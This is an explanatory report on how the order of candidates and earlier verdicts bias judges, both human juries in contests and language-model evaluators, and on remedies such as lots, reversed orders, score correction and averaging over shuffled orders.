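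Larger models tend to be less affected by the order of the list, but size is a poor guide to how stable a model will be. On two of Liu and colleagues' test sets, reordering reduced accuracy by only about three percentage points less for a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than for one with 2.2 billion. Zhang and colleagues found that stability did not improve steadily with size among Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The dataset mattered more than model size. Order influenced recommendations of books and clothes more than recommendations of films, possibly because the models had less useful information about books and clothes.

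Order can also have little effect in an ordinary listwise task. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes 15,000 rankings of five responses each. A response ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its place in the list, compared with 20% if order had no effect.

### How a model could come to favour a place

Three features of language models could make some places better than others, and they don't all push in the same direction.

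The causal mask could favour candidates near the front of the list. By the last layer, information about the first candidate may have spread through the whole list, while information about the last candidate is only in its own tokens and those after it. But the last candidate's representation can include comparisons with all the others, which might make its score more accurate without making it higher.

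The second is the encoding of distance, which in many models weakens attention between tokens as they get farther apart. If the answer comes right after the list, the last candidate is closest to it and may have more influence. But the job description is usually at the top, so the first résumés are closest to it, and the model may match them to the job more easily. Du and Liu changed how their model encodes positions partly to reduce this second problem.

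These influences could produce a U shape if candidates at both ends of the list gained, or a slope towards either end if one influence were stronger. A small change to the prompt, such as moving the job description from the top to the bottom, might therefore change which places do best.

The third is training. If "A" is the correct answer more often than "D" in the training data, a model can learn to choose "A" when it is unsure. It can also learn that "D" belongs in fourth place, as Du and Liu's model seems to have done. But uneven training answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to choose among options, they spread the correct answers evenly over all places, but the model's choices still depended on order. The model they started from may already have learned such preferences in its original training.

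The best evidence for the first two causes comes from the film experiment. Two versions of the model had the same training data and scoring method, but the difference was 3.09 places in one and 0.06 in the other. The researchers changed only how candidates draw on one another and how the model encodes their positions. They changed both together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They also tested a model without a causal mask, and its average ranks differed by 0.71 places. That suggests the mask matters, but this model also differed in several other ways.

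The amount of attention a candidate receives is not a reliable guide to whether a model will choose it. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) attributes the U shape to uneven attention over a long prompt. But Lin and colleagues measured attention in lists of 80 options and found that Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both mostly picked options near the front, even though Llama spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi gave more to later options.

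### Is last best?

Results from human contests suggest that AI evaluators will slightly favour candidates who come late in the list. The table compares this prediction with experiments that measured which places a model favoured among candidates or answers.

| Study | What the model judged | Places that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | 4 résumés | Last |
| Yin and colleagues | 2 résumés or colours | First if both are good, second if both are poor |
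| *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* | 5 responses | Almost no difference |
| Du and Liu, GLM-4-Plus | 15 résumés | Both ends |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 films, model trained for the task | Early-middle |
| Bito and colleagues | 15 to 50 films, model not trained for the task | Later places |
| Korikov and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet and Nova Pro | 90 passages | Front |
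| Lin and colleagues | Up to 160 options | Front |

Only two of the eight show a general late advantage, so "last is best" is a poor prediction for an AI evaluator. Restricting it to strong candidates, as the calibration explanation does, doesn't improve it. The strongest résumé in Roy and colleagues' study did best in last place, but in long lists the correct answer was hardest to find near the end.

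The memory explanation fits GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o better, because both favoured the two ends of a list. But Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave language models memory tests designed for people and found no human-like U shape at the list lengths they tried. The models did resemble people in other ways, such as falsely recognising words related to the ones on the list. So a U-shaped curve in an AI evaluator's rankings is weak evidence that the evaluator remembers candidates the way a juror does.

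The right remedy depends on the cause. If the first applicant does well because of the label "A", changing the labels will help. If the last does well because it is closest to the answer, adding text between the list and the answer might help. Neither change would correct an order effect caused by a human juror's poor memory.

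## Does one AI verdict affect the next?

In the best experiment so far, three language models were less likely to accept a research proposal if they had just accepted another. This is a contrast effect, like the ones in asylum courts and job interviews. The experiment can't show whether the models were reacting to the previous proposal or to their own verdict on it.

### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

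Li and Ding used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. Each model judged the same 30 proposals one by one within a single prompt. It did this for 200 random orders, which were the same for all three models, and so gave 6,000 verdicts.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval: 3.9 to 8.9 points).

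Shuffling the same 30 proposals could create up to 3.4 points of this gap even if Gemini were unbiased. It would create the full 3.4 points only if Gemini gave each proposal the same verdict in every batch. So shuffling explains at most about half of the 6.4-point gap, although 3.4 is not far below the bottom of the interval.

The raw gap can also make any contrast effect look smaller than it is. The judges were more generous in some batches than in others, and in a generous batch an acceptance is more likely to follow another acceptance.

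The better evidence comes from a statistical formula that Li and Ding fitted to the verdicts. It estimates each proposal's quality from its 200 verdicts and adjusts for how generous the judge was in each batch. This lets Li and Ding estimate how much earlier verdicts affect the next one when proposals are equally good and batches equally generous. Studies of people rarely have such a good measure of quality.

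### The formula, term by term

**log-odds of acceptance = quality + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + β₃A₃ + γF + u**

A₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it, and A₂ and A₃ do the same for the two proposals before that. The βs are the weights on these verdicts, so a negative β means contrast. F is 1 for the first proposal in the list and 0 for the rest, so γ is the effect of going first. The judge's generosity in a batch is u, which is the same for all 30 proposals and averages zero across batches.

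For Gemini, β₁ was −0.529. Suppose it would accept a certain proposal 70% of the time after rejecting the previous one. The log-odds of acceptance are then ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. If it had accepted the previous one instead, they would fall to 0.847 − 0.529 = 0.318, a 58% chance.

The effect was twice as large for Claude and lasted for more verdicts. If Claude would accept a proposal 70% of the time after rejecting the previous three, that chance falls to 45% if it accepted only the most recent of the three, and to 29% if it accepted all of them.

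| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals accepted | 68.6% | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| Earlier verdicts with a clear effect | The last one | The last one and the third-last | The last three |
| Weight of an acceptance just before | −0.529 | Negative | −1.055 |
| Effect of going first | −0.528, not clearly different from zero | Borderline | +1.879 |
| Variance of generosity between batches | 0.446 | 1.173 | 0.418 |

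Going first was a large advantage with Claude. Li and Ding calculated acceptance rates for six equally good proposals, using only the effect of the previous verdict and the effect of going first. Claude would accept the first proposal 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the others between 51% and 54%. The second does worst because it nearly always follows an acceptance, so what looks like an effect of position can really be an effect of the previous verdict. Gemini would accept the first proposal slightly less often than the others, 66% of the time compared with about 69%.

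The judges' generosity varied a lot between batches, even though every batch contained the same 30 proposals. For GPT-5.4-mini, a borderline proposal with a 50% chance of a favorable verdict in an average batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more generous, and about a 25% chance in one that much stricter. The formula doesn't explain why. The particular order of the proposals may have had an effect that the other terms don't capture, or the judge may have become generous or strict by chance early in the batch and stayed that way.

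### A test on new batches

Li and Ding then collected 100 new batches and checked whether the formula, with its values fixed from the first 200, could predict them. For each judge, they predicted how often an acceptance or a rejection would come one, two and three places before an acceptance or a rejection. The observed share fell inside the 95% prediction interval for 34 of the 36 predictions. Both misses were for GPT-5.4-mini, and chance alone would produce about two misses in 36.

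This is good evidence that the formula omits no large effect. It is weaker evidence that the previous verdict has an effect, because the prediction intervals were 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide, and Gemini's 6.4-point gap changes how often it accepts both proposals in a neighbouring pair by only about 1.4 points. A formula that ignored earlier verdicts might therefore have passed many of the same checks. Comparing the two formulas directly would be a better test.

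Li and Ding warn that other judges and tasks may need a different formula. Their experiment covers one set of proposals, and none of the three models is its company's strongest.

### Longer histories

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. The models judged each item either in a fresh conversation or in one that already contained 5 to 50 verdicts on other items. These earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

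History clearly mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Temkit writes that verdicts moved towards the prevailing answer. By the paper's own formula, however, "no" became 11 points less common after a mostly-"no" history and 10 points less common after a balanced one, while "yes" became 5 points more common after a mostly-"yes" history. On that reading, any history made the models more lenient, and a mostly-"no" history did so by about 6 points more than a mostly-"yes" one, which would be a contrast effect.

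The formula is probably right, at least for code. In one test with a mostly negative history, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 36 to 39 points on average. Without any history, the two models started their answers with "yes" only 13% and 14% of the time, so the share of "yes" answers must have risen, since it was too low to fall by that much.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* also reports a similar general leniency. Judging all the criteria in one prompt made the small model answer yes more often, but had much less effect on a larger model.

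Temkit also concluded that the position of earlier verdicts doesn't matter, because five extra "no" verdicts had the same effect at the start, at the end or spread through a history of 50. But the other 45 verdicts were balanced, and a fully balanced history produced about the same shift in these two models. The extra verdicts may have had no effect in any position, so this test can't show whether the most recent verdict matters most.

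Earlier verdicts affected the model's judgments about twice as much on items it was unsure of to begin with, similar to the pattern in umpires' close calls. When Temkit replaced the earlier verdicts with trivia questions and answers, the shift in code reviews fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier judging rather than from the length of the conversation.

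### Marks on a scale

The evidence from numerical marks also points mostly to contrast. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked four older models to score how well passages of text answered a search query, from 0 to 3. They compared the scores for passages that deserved a 2 when these followed four or eight passages that all deserved a 3 or all deserved a 0.

In batches of eight passages on ten topics, GPT-4o gave the later passages an average score of 1.08 when the first four were excellent and 1.67 when they were irrelevant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B also showed this contrast effect. Llama 2 70B showed it in the shortest batches, but in the longest ones it gave slightly higher scores after excellent passages. The same paper reports that Scholer and colleagues found the contrast effect in people doing this task in 2013.

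These experiments can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the competing passages, because the two batches contained different passages. To isolate an order effect, the researchers would also have to put the excellent passages last. Li and Ding's experiment doesn't have this problem, because every batch contained the same proposals.

In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with 49 topics and tried to reduce the shift by telling the models to imitate people with particular personalities. A prompt describing a very open-minded person reduced it in all eight versions of the test for Llama 3 70B, but in only two of eight for GPT-3.5. The researchers measured the size of the shift but not its direction, so their results don't show whether these models also tend towards contrast.

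### An earlier score for the same answer

A judge may also see an earlier score for the answer it is judging, for example when a writer submits a revised version. The earlier score's influence on the new one is called anchoring. It differs from a predecessor effect because only one candidate is involved.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

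The models may have been reacting to the fact that the text had failed before, rather than to the earlier score. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But the earlier score can matter too. For one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

Wrong labels had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages from a real company into three categories with 76.3% accuracy. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label for each message, accuracy fell to 68.5%. A judge that can investigate for itself may also be affected. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred correctly, but still marked the transfer as failed after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert.

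Anchoring pulls a verdict towards the earlier one, whereas Li and Ding's judges moved away from it. The two results are compatible because the earlier verdicts differ in relevance. An earlier score for the same answer could be evidence of its quality, so a judge might reasonably give it some weight. A verdict on a different proposal is much weaker evidence about the current one.

### How this compares with people

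The AI judges in Li and Ding's experiment were less likely to accept a proposal if they had just accepted another, and the effect ran in the same direction for the asylum judges, loan officers, umpires and interviewers. It was not obviously smaller for the AI judges than for the humans. For a proposal with about a 50% chance of acceptance, the fitted weights imply that a preceding acceptance lowers that chance by about 13 percentage points with Gemini and 26 with Claude. The drop was 23 points for loan officers on flat pay with middling approval rates, and five or six points in the German grant interviews. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the human ones are averages that include clear cases, where the previous verdict makes little difference.

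The effect also faded with distance in a similar way. Claude gave the previous verdict nearly three times the weight of the one before it, and the previous candidate influenced the German interviewers most.

These similarities may have different causes. The judge may compare each proposal with the previous one, or it may balance its verdicts to avoid a long run of acceptances. Li and Ding's formula includes the previous verdict but not the previous proposal's quality. Since good proposals usually get accepted, the weight it gives that verdict could reflect the effect of following a good proposal.

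A language model could plausibly balance its verdicts. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which GPT models showed the gambler's fallacy when predicting sequences. But models can also repeat themselves. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 produced coin tosses that would look random to a person, then switched abruptly to copying a regular pattern once it had seen enough of it. Neither result shows what a model does when it is supposed to judge each proposal on its merits.

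It seems unlikely that the judges balanced their verdicts by aiming for a fixed number of acceptances. If they had, an acceptance three places back should affect the next verdict as much as the latest one, but for Claude its effect was less than a third as large. The number of acceptances should also be similar in every batch, but it varied widely.

### Experiments that would settle the cause

Editing the prompt would help separate the two causes. The table shows how the next proposal's chance of acceptance should change after the judge accepts a strong proposal.

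| Change to the prompt | If the judge compares proposals | If the judge balances its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Change the previous verdict to "reject" | No change | Rises |
| Swap the previous proposal with a weaker one from elsewhere in the list, but keep the verdict "accept" | Rises | No change |
| Keep the previous proposal, but remove the verdict on it | No change | Rises |

Both causes could be at work, in which case all three edits would raise the chance, but by different amounts.

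The judge may treat a forged acceptance of a terrible proposal as a mistake and become stricter to compensate. The first edit would therefore work best after a borderline proposal, which the judge sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects. Li and Ding's data already contain many natural examples, so adding the previous proposal's quality to their formula would be an easy first step.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a design that, with a small change, could test whether one numerical mark affects the next. Before the answer to be judged, the prompt shows a good example, a poor one or both, each with its score. This is meant to make the judge's marks more consistent, but researchers could also show the good example with the poor one's score. They could then see whether the next mark depends on the example's text, which would mean the judge is comparing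 answers, or on its score, which would mean the judge is reacting to the earlier mark.

A third possibility is that the judge avoids repeating a word. Temkit tested this by asking whether code should be rejected instead of whether it was ready for use, so that "yes" became the negative verdict. With only 21 pieces of code and two models, the results were too uncertain to show whether the word or its meaning mattered more.

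## What organisers can do when a contest runs only once

A researcher can edit a prompt and ask an AI judge again, but a jury can't forget a final it has already heard. Organisers therefore have to set rules beforehand to limit order effects or adjust the marks afterwards. Their rules make contests fairer in several ways, but there is little evidence that any of them removes order effects.

### Drawing lots

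The Queen Elisabeth Competition draws lots for its running order, as do the apparatus finals in gymnastics, under a 2015 rule that Joustra and colleagues quote. A draw stops organisers from giving their favourites the best places and gives everyone the same chance of a good place, but some places are still better than others.

Before the draw for a women's gymnastics final, all eight finalists can expect an average place of 4.5, so nobody has an advantage. Each later place raises the expected execution score by 0.044 standard deviations, so after the draw the gymnast who goes first can expect a score about 0.15 standard deviations lower than she would get from an average place, and the one who goes last can expect 0.15 more. This luck evens out over many finals, but a gymnast may reach only one Olympic final. Wang and Pananjady make the same point about any contest that runs once, since the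 organisers have to settle on one order even when they choose it at random.

A draw can also let the wrong person win. If going late raises scores enough, the best candidate can lose by going first when a close rival goes last. This can happen even though the draw was fair beforehand, since both had the same risk of going first.

### Changing the order between rounds

In music competitions, the same people may go first or last in every round. Bindas and colleagues recommend having different contestants open and close each stage. The National Chopin Competition in Miami tried this in 2025 by using different starting letters. The researchers add that organisers should choose letters to suit the contestants' names. If no surname begins with X, Y or Z, for example, starting at X puts the same person first as starting at A.

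If two rounds count equally and each step later in the order adds the same advantage, reversing the order in the second round cancels the position effect exactly. In a field of 12, whoever plays third in one round plays tenth in the other, and everyone's two places add up to 13. Reversal works less well if only the first few places are bad, as in the Japanese piano competition. A pianist who plays first and then last still has one bad round, while a pianist in the middle of a large field has none. Reversal also can't help anyone who was eliminated in the first round because of a bad place.

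Starting at a different letter does little about predecessor effects, because most contestants still follow the same person. Reversing the order gives them a new predecessor.

### Putting the leaders last

In figure skating, the results of the first round decide the order in the second. At the 2026 Winter Olympics, the 24 men in the free skating performed in the exact reverse order of their rank after the short programme, according to the International Skating Union's *Men Single Skating Free Skating Start List* (2026).

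This order can widen the leaders' advantage, but it may make contrast effects more equal across skaters, because each one follows someone who did slightly worse in the first round. A random draw can put one skater after the favourite and another after the weakest.

The order also shows judges how well each skater has already done. In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty found that skating judges relied on first-round scores despite instructions not to. The study used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. These people are almost equally good, so a sudden jump in marks at the cut-off needs an explanation other than skill.

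The 2026 start list shows how small a difference at a cut-off can be. Cha Junhwan, sixth after the short programme with 92.72 points, warmed up with the top six, while Kévin Aymoz, seventh with 92.64, warmed up with the group below. A judge who noticed only the groups might think the two were much further apart than 0.08 points. Courty concludes that relying on earlier results makes the final rankings less accurate, particularly when the order gives only a rough idea of those results.

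### Letting producers choose

Eurovision's producers took over the running order in 2013. Part of their task was to keep songs of the same genre apart so that each would stand out, according to ESC Insight's *Judge, Jury, and the Execution of the Eurovision Song Contest* (2013). Separating similar songs could weaken predecessor effects, since in the German interviews the previous candidate mattered more when the two candidates were similar. But the producers also decide who gets the late places, so the contestants no longer have equal chances.

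Jon Ola Sand, who ran the contest at the time, said the running order had no significant effect on the result, according to a comment the article's author posted below the article. The 101 songs from 2009 to 2012 are too few to show whether this is true for the juries, and later results can't show it either because the order is no longer random.

### Performances that don't count

Organisers could let the judges watch someone who isn't competing before the contest begins. This should help if early contestants suffer because judges have nobody to compare them with. Suppose a judge marks contestants by their rank among those seen so far, using the formula r/(t + 1). The table shows how often each of three contestants would win if the order were random and the extra performers came from the same pool.

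| Extra performers | First contestant wins | Second wins | Third wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| One | 29.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Two | 30.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |

Adding one extra performer halves the gap between the first and last contestants, from 16.7 percentage points to 8.3. Adding a second reduces it only to 6.7.

The best evidence for this remedy comes from the handball coaches who marked early players less cautiously after watching the best and worst performances from an earlier trial. How much it would help depends on the contest. In the *Great British Bake Off*, order made no difference after the first dish, so one extra dish might remove the whole effect. In the Japanese piano competition, the first contestant would be judged second, so the penalty might fall from 0.117 standard deviations to 0.077. In New Wave, excluding the opening singers from the analysis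 hardly changed the late advantage, so an extra singer would probably help little.

### Dropping the extreme marks

A figure skating panel has up to nine judges. For each element, the International Skating Union ignores the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest, according to its *Figure Skating Rules*. This limits the effect of one biased judge, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

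Suppose that five judges would give a gymnast 8.2, 8.4, 8.5, 8.6 and 9.3 if order had no effect. Without the highest and lowest marks, the average is 8.5. If all five judges take off 0.2 because she goes first, the marks become 8.0, 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 9.1, and the average falls by the full 0.2, to 8.3. If only the strictest judge had taken off 0.2, dropping the lowest mark would have removed the penalty.

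The women's gymnastics finals also left out the highest and lowest execution marks, but later gymnasts still scored higher.

Bindas and colleagues compared several ways of combining votes. Students ranked eight landscape photographs, then ranked them again after a break, with the photographs presented in a different order. The table gives Kendall's tau between the group's two results, where 1 means identical rankings.

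| How the researchers combined the rankings | 19 students, 40-minute break | 19 other students, 40-minute break | 11 students, five-week break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 0.36 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Without the highest and lowest mark | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Without the top and bottom 20% of marks | 0.40 | 0.89 | −0.04 |
| Without the 20% of jurors furthest from the average | 0.33 | 0.71 | −0.15 |

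Dropping marks or jurors hardly improved agreement, and sometimes reduced it. The researchers conclude that order affected the results in the first and last columns. But nobody ranked the photographs twice in the same order, so the students may have changed their minds for reasons other than order.

Excluding the jurors who disagree most with the rest could even strengthen an order effect. If most of a jury penalises the first pianist, the marks of a juror who doesn't will look unusual.

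Judges may also change their marks to fit in with the panel. *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007) found that judges at the World Figure Skating Championships from 2001 to 2003 adjusted their scores to reach a certain level of agreement with the others. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that their marks are right. The International Skating Union now uses software to look for unusual marks and can sanction judges who repeatedly make errors, which may give judges another reason to stay close to their colleagues.

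### Detailed rules and separate panels

Organisers can also leave judges less to decide. In figure skating, a separate panel of three officials identifies each element, such as a jump or spin, and its level of difficulty. Each element has a base value, which the judges raise or lower on a scale from −5 to +5 according to how well the skater performed it. The ISU expects them to do this without comparing each skater with all the others. If they succeeded, neither a skater's place in the running order nor the previous skater would affect the marks.

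Gymnastics has a similar system, with one panel for difficulty and another for execution. Joustra and colleagues argue that order can't bias the difficulty score, because gymnasts can appeal against it, unlike the execution score. Order affected women's execution scores, where judges also assess artistry, but had no clear effect on men's. This fits the idea that detailed rules help reduce order effects, but comparing the same sport before and after a rule change would be better evidence.

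Training judges may not be enough to remove order effects. ESC Insight points out that the skating judges studied in *Save the last dance for me* had extensive training and showed no bias towards their own countries, but later skaters still got higher marks.

### Marking everyone at the end

Evidence seems to conflict on whether judges should wait until the end to score. Unkelbach and Memmert report preliminary laboratory evidence that waiting removed judges' early caution, but later songs in Eurovision had a similar advantage with or without the wait.

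Both results could be right, because the laboratory research was about judges avoiding extreme marks for early performances, while the Eurovision study was about average marks. Waiting could make judges less cautious without making them less favourable to later songs.

Waiting also has practical drawbacks. Oral examinations and Olympic events often need a mark immediately, and judges who wait have to remember more. Wang and Pananjady warn that if judges can instead change earlier marks, a judge with a favourite could mark down the strongest rivals. The Japanese piano judges were allowed to change earlier marks, and the first pianists still did worse.

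Recordings would let jurors rely less on memory. In 2013, Eurovision's juries watched a dress rehearsal once and had to rank every song by 11 p.m. that night. ESC Insight proposed restoring a former deadline of 9 a.m. the next day, so that jurors could watch songs again and compare them directly. Jurors would still remember their first viewing, but they could check their first impressions.

Unkelbach and Memmert prefer another solution, in which judges treat each performance as a separate case rather than part of a series. German referees who judged fouls this way gave more yellow cards. But those referees saw unconnected scenes in random order, and it is unclear how a jury watching a contest could treat each performance separately.

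### Different orders for different jurors

Eurovision's juries and viewers vote on different performances, so they don't need the same running order. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya suggest reversing the order for the juries. If the two votes count equally and order affects them as it seemed to from 2009 to 2012, reversing it would cut the average correlation between performing later and ranking better from about 0.17 to 0.03. But the effect on juries could have been due to chance, and if so, reversal would achieve much less.

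ESC Insight wanted to give every juror a different order. With 26 songs and 13 jurors, one juror would start at song 1, the next at song 3, the next at song 5, and so on. Each would watch to the end of the list and then go back to the beginning.

This plan nearly equalises the songs' average places. Odd-numbered songs would take only the odd places, from 1 to 25, and even-numbered songs only the even places, from 2 to 26, so only odd-numbered songs could go first and only even-numbered songs could go last. Nearly every juror would also see each song after the same one, so any effect of the preceding song would remain. Reversing the order for half the jurors would give every song the same average place and most songs two different predecessors.

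Readers of the article objected that so many separate screenings would be expensive, and that order should matter less to jurors who already know the songs. But in New Wave, order mattered about as much on the second and third days as on the first, even though the judges had already heard the singers. At a live concert, jurors can hear the performances in different orders only if some of them judge from recordings.

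### Correcting the marks afterwards

Wang and Pananjady propose an algorithm that computes a corrected ranking from the marks and the running order. They assume that the judge gives the t-th contestant a mark of r/(t + 1), apart from random errors, where r is the contestant's rank among those who have performed so far. For each contestant, the algorithm finds the whole number r that brings r/(t + 1) closest to the actual mark, then inserts the contestant at that rank among those who have already performed.

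The table shows five contestants who perform in the order A, B, C, D, E. D is the best, A is the worst, and E is the second worst.

| Contestant | True rank (5 is best) | Mark | Rank so far, from the bottom | Corrected ranking, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 of 1 | A |
| B | 3 | 2/3 | 2 of 2 | A, B |
| C | 4 | 3/4 | 3 of 3 | A, B, C |
| D | 5 | 4/5 | 4 of 4 | A, B, C, D |
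| E | 2 | 1/3 | 2 of 5 | A, E, B, C, D |

The marks alone put E below A, because E followed three strong contestants. The algorithm puts E in the right place, but small errors in the marks can undo the correction. If E had received 0.2 instead of 1/3, the closest fraction would be 1/6, and E would come last again. Rounding can also cause mistakes in longer contests. When marks are in tenths, the tenth contestant gets 0.5 for a rank of either 5 or 6, since 5/11 and 6/11 both round to 0.5.

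In simulations where the marks followed the formula with some added noise, the algorithm produced better rankings than the marks alone, especially for early contestants. Its results were mixed with the online workers who rated circles. When 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order, their marks alone already gave good rankings, and the algorithm made them worse by overcorrecting. But it improved the rankings when the researchers chose an order likely to cause mistakes, such as the one in the table.

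A version of the algorithm accounts for how many similar candidates the judge has seen before, and corrects less when the number is higher. In an experiment with ten circles, it beat the workers' own marks when the researchers set this number to 5 or 10. The researchers could see which settings worked because they knew the circles' true sizes, but contest organisers don't know the true ranking. The researchers suggest choosing the number that makes two judges' corrected rankings agree most closely, but judges who share a bias can agree on the wrong ranking.

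A contest with a random order is more like the experiment with every possible order than the one with a specially chosen order. The algorithm might therefore do more harm than good in an ordinary final. It also can't remove a general advantage for later contestants, like the one in New Wave, because the formula gives the same average mark at every place. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the algorithm alongside the marks rather than instead of them. In hiring, for example, an employer could look again at a candidate whom the two rankings place differently.

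### The same remedies for an AI judge

Instead of an extra performer, an employer can put a dummy candidate at the top of the list and ignore its result. Li and Ding's formula suggests that one dummy may not be enough when a model gives its verdicts one by one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one dummy would remove the large advantage of going first but leave the first real proposal in second place, the worst position, so the employer would need two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a dummy would make little difference, because going first had no clear effect.

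A panel of different models has the same weakness as a human panel. All three of Li and Ding's judges were less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting another, so dropping the most extreme results wouldn't remove this contrast effect. It might remove the advantage of going first, which was large only with Claude.

The table gives counterparts for other remedies and the most relevant evidence from experiments with language models.

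| Remedy in contests | Counterpart for an AI judge | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | Shuffle the list once | With four résumés, how often the strongest won still depended on its place |
| Putting the leaders last | Sort candidates by an earlier score | Indirect: most models gave lower scores when they saw an earlier failing score |
| Keeping similar songs apart | Keep similar applications apart | Li and Ding's random orders could show whether similar neighbours affect each other more |
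| Showing judges earlier performances | Include fixed examples with their scores | Researchers have used examples to make scores more consistent, which is a different aim from reducing order effects |
| Detailed marking rules | Use a detailed rubric | Tested: the order of the scores or criteria in the rubric can create a new order effect |
| Marking everyone at the end | Ask for a ranking after the whole list | Tested: rankings still depended on order |
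| Watching recordings again | Put the whole list in the prompt twice | Repeating prompts improved accuracy on general questions, but those tests didn't measure order effects in judging |
| Correcting for order afterwards | Adjust for the places that the model favours | Tested on film rankings: the favoured places evened out, but rankings from different orders agreed much less |

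## Shuffling, averaging and balanced orders

An employer who uses an AI judge instead of a jury can rerun it on the same applications in several orders and average the results. This does more than shuffling the list once, which only gives every candidate the same chance of a good position in the list, as drawing lots does in a contest.

Suppose again that a judge adds nothing to the first candidate's score, 0.6 points to the second's and 1.2 to the third's. A, B and C deserve 8, 7 and 4. With one random order, B beats A one time in six. With the average of two random orders, B beats A one time in 36. If the second order is the reverse of the first, B never beats A, because every candidate gets the same 1.2 extra points in total. Averaged over all six orders, the scores are 8.6, 7.6 and 4.6, so the gaps between the candidates are correct.

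An evaluator that averages over every possible order is order-independent, because it uses the same set of orders however the candidates are first listed. Four candidates have only 24 possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800, which would take 42 days at one second per order. In practice, people have to use just a few orders, which they can draw at random or choose carefully.

Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes in every order. If it overrates long résumés regardless of order, the averaged ranking will still place them too high.

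### Combining several rankings

Scores are easy to average, but rankings need a rule for combining them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed a method called permutation self-consistency, which has three steps:

1. Shuffle the list and ask the model to rank it.
2. Repeat this with new shuffles and the same instructions. The researchers used 20 shuffles.
3. Find the ranking that is closest to all the rankings the model produced.

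The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. In the researchers' example, a model ranks three passages by how well they answer the question "what are shrews?" Passage A says that cats hunt shrews, B says what kind of animal a shrew is, and C says how shrews find prey. The right ranking is B, C, A. Suppose shuffling the passages three times produces the rankings C, A, B; B, A, C; and B, C, A. The table compares these three rankings with every possible ranking.

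| Possible ranking | Distance from C, A, B | Distance from B, A, C | Distance from B, C, A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 0 | **3** |
| C, A, B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

B, C, A has the smallest total, so the method returns the right ranking even though two of the three runs were wrong. With ten candidates there are 3,628,800 rankings to compare, but algorithms can find the closest one, or come near it, without checking them all.

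A simpler rule, the Borda count, averages each candidate's ranks. Here B's average rank is 1.67, C's is 2 and A's is 2.33, which gives the same result. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that combining the rankings from two orders this way gave better search results than using one, but took twice the computation. Another rule, which gives extra weight to the top places, also helped there. Tang and colleagues found that it achieved about 94% of the improvement of their own method, so the exact rule seems to matter less than combining several orders.

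Tang and colleagues also prove that, with enough shuffles, their method will find the true ranking if each run puts some randomly chosen candidates in the right order and ranks the rest at random. Real models don't always meet this assumption. If a model ranks the same weak candidate too high in every run, more shuffles won't correct the error.

### How much a few orders help

In the original experiments, the method improved results for all seven models on all three sorting tasks. When GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, its agreement with the correct ranking (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.835 to 0.896. For the much weaker Llama 2 7B, it rose from 0.087 to 0.242. Search rankings were harder to improve, but the method did so in 13 of 16 tests. RankVicuna, which had been trained on shuffled lists, improved little or got slightly worse.

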